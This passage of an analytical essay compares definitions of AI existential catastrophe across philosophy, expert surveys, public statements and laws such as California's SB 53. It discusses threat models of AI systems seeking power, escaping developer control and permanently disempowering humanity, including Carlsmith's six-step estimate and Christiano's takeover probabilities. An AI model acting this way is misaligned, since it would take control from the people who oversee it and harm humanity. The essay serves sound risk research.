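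Even people who can rank every outcome have trouble combining views when they are unsure which is right. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare three views, on which a common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8 times as much as the best future. With equal confidence in each, the average is 0.53. This assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on all three views, but there are other ways to put the views on a common scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill apply several of them to a choice between two options. The safe option has a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia. The bold option has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. Under one method the bold option is far worse than extinction, and under another it is much better than the safe option.

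Cremer and Kemp object that abstract definitions hide moral and empirical assumptions, which can distort which risks people study and what policies they recommend. They suggest separating the study of catastrophe and extinction from the ethics of whether humanity should exist. One reply under *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* makes a similar complaint more briefly, saying that the definition depends entirely on the opaque word "value".

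This criticism is fair, but Bostrom's and Ord's classes also rely on value judgments, though less visibly, in words such as "dismally" and "terrible". With a table of numbers, a critic can at least see which entry to dispute. The table would be more useful if it also recorded who dies, who rules and whether anyone can change course, since people with different values could then use those columns to assign their own numbers.

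Percentages can also give the wrong impression of how good a future would be. A contributor to *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns of a "missing mood" in the essays' framing. A future worth one hundred-thousandth of the best sounds barren, but it might be far happier than any society in history, with lives that the people living them would never want to give up.

### Futures worse than extinction

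All the values so far have been zero or more. The review of *Better Futures* calls this a major mistake in the model of multiplied factors, because multiplying factors between 0 and 1 can never give a negative value, and futures with negative value aren't hard to imagine. *No Easy Eutopia* does include such futures elsewhere. On one of the views it compares, the worst feasible future is 10,000 times as bad as the best is good. MacAskill says that his series is mainly about making good futures better. He also says he would give suffering perhaps four to ten times as much weight as happiness.

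If the AI lock-in involves so much suffering that its value is −200 instead of 2, expected value falls from 32.3 to 2, even though the probabilities are unchanged. The lock-in now accounts for 45 of the 98 points lost, as many as mediocre survival, and extinction still accounts for 5. A mediocre future worth 10 would be worth five times the expected value, which makes it a eucatastrophe.

Under maxipok, extinction and the lock-in count as equally bad, whatever their values. In the original example this hardly matters, since moving one percentage point of probability from the lock-in to extinction lowers expected value by only 0.02 points. With the lock-in at −200, the same change raises it by 2 points, more than the 0.9 gained by moving a percentage point from extinction to the near-best future. Moving the percentage point from the lock-in to the near-best future would gain still more, 2.9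 points, so it doesn't follow that anyone should aim at extinction.

If the lock-in is worth −300, expected value is −13 and Greaves's formula no longer works. The right-hand side becomes negative, so an event that changes nothing satisfies the inequality and counts as an existential catastrophe, while immediate extinction, which raises expected value to zero, does not. Greaves anticipates this problem. Her definitions use premature extinction as the benchmark for how bad a catastrophe must be, and she says that anyone who doesn't think extinction would be enormously bad needs a different benchmark. The best future could serve as one, since it is worth 100 however terrible the alternatives are, but the definition would again need a limit on how far below it a tolerable future may fall.

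## How surveys, open letters and laws define AI catastrophe

Survey questions, public statements and laws about AI catastrophe rarely use expected values, because their wording has to be clear to a general audience. Many use phrases that, like Bostrom's 2002 definition, cover more than extinction, but these phrases may not have come from his definition.

### What would count as influence

Citing Bostrom's definition is strong evidence that it influenced a document. If a document doesn't cite him but pairs extinction with a permanent loss that people survive, the evidence is weaker because other people could have thought of the same pairing, and merely sharing his worry about AI is not evidence of influence.

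The definition could also have spread without the four classes. When Bostrom announced the paper to the Foresight Institute's readers, he described existential risks as ways in which humankind could "go extinct or have its potential permanently destroyed", a description that doesn't mention classes such as crunches or shrieks. Bostrom (2009) later repeated the two-part definition in an article on the future of humanity, citing his 2002 paper.

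Academic work on existential risk easily passes the strict test. Kasirzadeh, for example, quotes the 2002 entry on badly programmed superintelligence. It is harder to judge whether the surveys, statements and laws that most people encounter pass it.

### Warnings before 2002

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, so it would be the last invention people needed to make. Klainerman notes in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) that, for Good, this depended on the machine remaining controllable enough. Alan Turing had already suggested in a 1951 lecture that machines might eventually take control.

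The philosopher John Leslie surveyed threats of human extinction in *The End of the World* (1996), including replacement by machines, and estimated the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 30%. Yudkowsky had published the story of the machine that converts the solar system by the summer of 2001.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, came closest to describing an AI catastrophe without extinction. His essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (*Wired*, April 2000) quotes a long passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, that Joy had found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In one of the passage's scenarios, people drift into such dependence on machines that they have no practical choice but to accept the machines' decisions. In another, a small elite controls the machines and keeps everyone else contented but no freer than domestic animals. The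 first scenario is an early version of gradual disempowerment, and the second is an early version of the shriek in which a superintelligence's owners impose their values.

Bostrom's contribution was therefore a single category covering both extinction and permanent losses suffered by survivors, not the idea that AI might kill us, escape our control or leave us in comfortable captivity.

### The survey question and where it came from

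AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents for 2016 and 738 for 2022. The best-known survey question is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

The question has the same two-part form as Bostrom's definition, and its phrase "permanent and severe" closely matches his "permanently and drastically". But the question concerns humans' power, whereas Bostrom's definition concerns the potential of intelligent life, which may include machines. The similar wording alone is weak evidence that his definition influenced the question.

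A different question in the same surveys provides better evidence. Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller ran an earlier survey of AI experts, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) includes among the major ones. Their survey asked experts to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist and to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, the worst of which was "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". AI Impacts asks almost the same question with the same five grades, but words the worst option as "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

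The resemblance is too close to be a coincidence, and Grace was affiliated with Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute when she ran the 2016 survey. The influence therefore probably came through Bostrom's later questionnaire rather than the 2002 paper itself. AI Impacts narrowed his term to extinction in this question and used a broader phrase in the other. I know of no direct source for the word "disempowerment", which fits at least as well with the older worry about control.

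### How the answers depend on the question

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. About 15% of the people contacted took part. Participants answered the question about overall impact and one of three randomly assigned questions about extinction or disempowerment.

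| What respondents estimated | Respondents | Mean | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Extremely bad" long-run impact, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 9% | 5% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |

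The last row should not be higher than the second, because extinction caused by AI that people can't control is one kind of extinction caused by AI, and it can't be more likely than all kinds together. The gap between the two means is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller 2022 survey also had medians of 10% for the last row and 5% for the second. Perhaps a specific way for things to go wrong is easier to imagine than an unspecified one.

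The low mean in the first row is also odd, because an "extremely bad" impact should include both extinction and permanent disempowerment. The format may explain it, since respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, and any points they gave to the worst one had to come from the other four. Grace and colleagues suggest, based on the similar medians, that most "extremely bad" answers refer to extinction or disempowerment, but the means offer less support for that reading.

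AI Impacts published its next survey in September 2026, using answers it had collected in December 2024. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three wordings of the extinction question, the mean answer from 1,489 people was 18.2%, and 51% of them put the risk at 10% or more.

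The median for the general question had therefore doubled in about a year, but opinion changed less than that suggests. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a small rise in the share answering 10% or more can move the median from 5% to 10%. In 2023, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents had already answered 10% or more, depending on the wording, and the mean for the general question rose by only about two percentage points. Opinions also remain far apart. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% for what appears to be the same survey.

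As Portfolio warns, it's wrong to report the 10% as a chance of extinction. Grace and colleagues' question combines extinction with disempowerment, so a researcher who gives extinction 1% and disempowerment 9% contributes the same number as one who gives extinction the full 10%.

The phrase has spread beyond AI Impacts. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts about "the downfall of humanity". Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* gives the newspaper's definition as extinction caused by advanced AI before 2050 or a comparably permanent and serious loss of human control over the future. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the chance at 60–80%, while other respondents considered it low or refused to estimate it.

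*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the AI Impacts wording for an audience at Harvard. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the mean among AI researchers in 2023. People who attend such an event probably worry more than most, and the survey also added the word "unimpeded" and offered ranges instead of asking for exact numbers.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. The models probably learned from texts that included the expert surveys, so their 10% estimate isn't independent of those surveys.

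The popular term "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom", has no fixed meaning. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) presents it in the main text as the risk of extinction from uncontrolled superintelligence, but defines it in a footnote as the probability of existentially catastrophic outcomes.

### Estimates that separate the outcomes

Some people have divided their own estimates more finely. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did so in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote in 2021 for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He broke the danger into six claims about the world by 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming that the previous ones were true:

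1. People will be able to build AI systems with advanced skills that can plan and understand the strategic value of power, at a feasible cost (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems will seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
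5. This will grow until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity (40%).
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%. By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The sixth claim matters most for the definition. Carlsmith counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it drastically reduces the value of the paths that civilization could realistically take. This is closer to Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, which is based on lost expected value, than to the 2002 classes. Under Carlsmith's definition, people could lose power permanently and things could still go well, an outcome he gives a 5% chance if disempowerment occurs. The AI Impacts question includes disempowerment in the bad outcome, so respondents cannot make that distinction.

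In April 2023, Paul Christiano published estimates for three overlapping outcomes.

| Outcome | Christiano's estimate in 2023 |
| --- | --- |
| AI takes over at some point | 22% |
| Most humans die within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete | 20% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within those ten years | 46% |

The 20% is the sum of 11% for deaths caused by a takeover and 9% for deaths from other causes, such as a more destructive war. The 46% is the sum of the 22% for takeover, the same 9%, and 15% for mistakes such as creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments. He warned that his numbers varied from day to day and had about half a significant figure.

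Christiano's "chance of doom" could therefore be 20% or 46% without any change in his beliefs. The larger figure is closer to Bostrom's broad idea of existential risk. Neither is an estimate of the chance of extinction, because a catastrophe that kills most people may leave survivors.

These distinctions are easily lost in public debate. Klainerman reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The headline presents this as support for a warning about extinction, but Christiano earlier estimated that only about half of takeovers would kill most people.

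### What the public statements name

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* for experts and public figures to sign. It calls for the world to give "the risk of extinction from AI" the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind among the statement's hundreds of signatories.

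The organisers say they kept the statement short because people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. The word "extinction" also makes signing easier, because people don't have to agree on whether humans should become posthuman or what a good future would contain. But readers can't infer from the signatures how the signatories view a permanent dictatorship run by machines. The statement also omits the half of the 2002 definition that concerns survivors, so it isn't evidence that the definition influenced it.

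In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, another organisation that campaigns on AI risk, published a broader statement. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that people can do it safely and controllably. The introduction lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and disempowerment to losses of freedom and dignity, "and even potential human extinction". The word "even" marks extinction as the most extreme concern, whereas Bostrom puts it in the same category as a drastic and permanent loss of potential. The other losses in the introduction also need not be permanent. The introduction has at least as much in common with Joy's essay as with Bostrom's paper.

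Governments have tended to use vaguer terms. In the Bletchley Declaration, signed at the first global AI summit in 2023, 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI, without specifying how much harm would count as catastrophic.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment written for governments, uses the term "loss of control" for a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely difficult or impossible. The term describes a situation rather than a particular outcome, and that situation could lead to many outcomes, including humanity's marginalisation or extinction. The experts cite Good's 1965 article and the AI Impacts survey, which by the standard used here is direct evidence that they drew on the older tradition of concern about control.

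### Deaths and dollars in the law

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced AI model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, by escaping the control of its developer or user, or by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed it.

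New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a similar test for "critical harm". It set the threshold at the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through weapons of the same kinds or through criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention. Amendments later brought the act closer to California's law.

Neither law measures lost potential. Under SB 53, 51 deaths count as a catastrophe just as eight billion do, and $1 billion in damage counts even if the owners rebuild everything within a year. These thresholds would define existential risk poorly, but they serve a different purpose. A law limited to extinction risks would leave regulators arguing about unprecedented events, and nobody could enforce it after an extinction. A low threshold also covers smaller accidents that might give warning of larger ones.

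Researchers use much higher thresholds. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts assessed 24 risks over three rounds and could revise their estimates after seeing each other's reasoning. Examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts thought that 18 of the risks each had a greater than 10% chance of reaching that level by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. Hurricane Katrina alone cost more than $100 billion in 2005, so these estimates are not forecasts of human extinction.

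IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports another criterion from the same study, civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy. This criterion comes closest to lost potential because it could apply even if nobody died, but it doesn't require the damage to be permanent.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which compares the predictions of experts and skilled forecasters, has asked how likely AI is to cause a disaster that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to *Bloomberg* via Insider.gr. That is about 800 million people, but the disaster would count as endurable in Bostrom's scheme if the survivors recovered. An earlier tournament by the institute put the chance of extinction from AI this century at about 3%, according to IDM.

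### What each wording gains and loses

The definitions cover different events. AI is the cause in every column of the table, but in the middle columns it takes power without killing anyone.

| Definition | Everyone dies | Machines rule forever and most good things are lost | Machines rule forever and life is excellent | Two million people die and civilization recovers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
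| Bostrom's definition of 2002 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Extinction or disempowerment (AI Impacts) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the loss of power is severe enough | No |
| Extinction (Center for AI Safety) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Loss of control (*International AI Safety Report 2026*) | Only if the AI is out of control | Yes | Yes | Only if the AI is out of control |
| Catastrophic risk (SB 53) | Yes, if one incident causes it in a listed way | Only if the takeover causes enough damage | Only if the takeover causes enough damage | Yes, if one incident causes it in a listed way |

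Bostrom defines existential risk partly by humanity's loss of potential, while Grace and colleagues ask about its loss of power. In the comments under *AI Impacts survey December 2023 edition*, one reader points out that some respondents may think severe disempowerment would be good. A supporter of AI succession could give it a 90% chance and look forward to it, and that answer would still count towards the same total as answers from respondents who fear it. Bostrom's definition avoids this problem, but people have to agree on which potential is valuable before they can apply it.

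Extinction is much easier to recognise. Forecasters with opposite moral views can agree on what would make a prediction of extinction false, although nobody would be left to confirm that it was true. Such a prediction also addresses whether people will live, which they urgently want to know. But defining catastrophe as extinction would exclude even a world in which machines kept people in permanent misery, and a law or research programme aimed only at extinction might neglect the precautions that would prevent such a world.

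"Disempowerment" seems to offer a compromise, because we can describe who makes decisions without first agreeing on what makes life good. But the term needs a baseline, and most people have little say over humanity's direction today. It isn't obvious how much influence they would have to lose to count as disempowered, or whether humanity would have kept its power if only a few hundred people still controlled the machines.

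Defining catastrophe by deaths and dollar losses avoids most of these arguments. It works well for disasters that happen on a particular day but badly for gradual disempowerment, which could happen without any single incident that kills people or destroys property.

### How people respond to the difference

YouGov polled 1,770 American adults about AI for Yahoo News in October 2025. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% that it would become too advanced for humans to control. The ten-point gap suggests that some people expect a loss of control without expecting destruction. Neither question mentioned permanence, so the gap doesn't show how many people fear a lasting dystopia.

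Comparisons between polls are less reliable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% of Americans believed that AI poses risks to humanity, and presents it as support for a 2023 YouGov finding that 43% were at least somewhat concerned about extinction. The two results may reflect the same level of concern, but the Reuters/Ipsos poll's broader wording could also account for much of the difference. In September 2026, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reported a higher figure for what sounds like fear of extinction. Public concern may have grown, or people may agree more readily that AI "could" do something than that it is likely to.

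People also rank AI catastrophe lower when they can compare it with other problems. In a YouGov survey of 51,993 Americans, conducted for Anthropic in late 2025, a rogue AI destroying civilization came last among respondents' fears, at 27%, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*. Job losses came first at 64%, followed by losing the ability to think for oneself at 56%.

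Researchers show a similar pattern. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, since someone can give a disaster a 10% chance and still worry more about something already happening.

None of these surveys measures how much estimates change when a question about extinction also includes disempowerment. To measure that, researchers would have to ask one random group about extinction alone and another about extinction or disempowerment, with the same deadline and the same way of answering. Otherwise, a difference in the way of answering could outweigh the effect of including disempowerment. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of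 magnitude depending on how researchers asked. The graduates gave much lower answers when they first saw the odds of other unlikely events.
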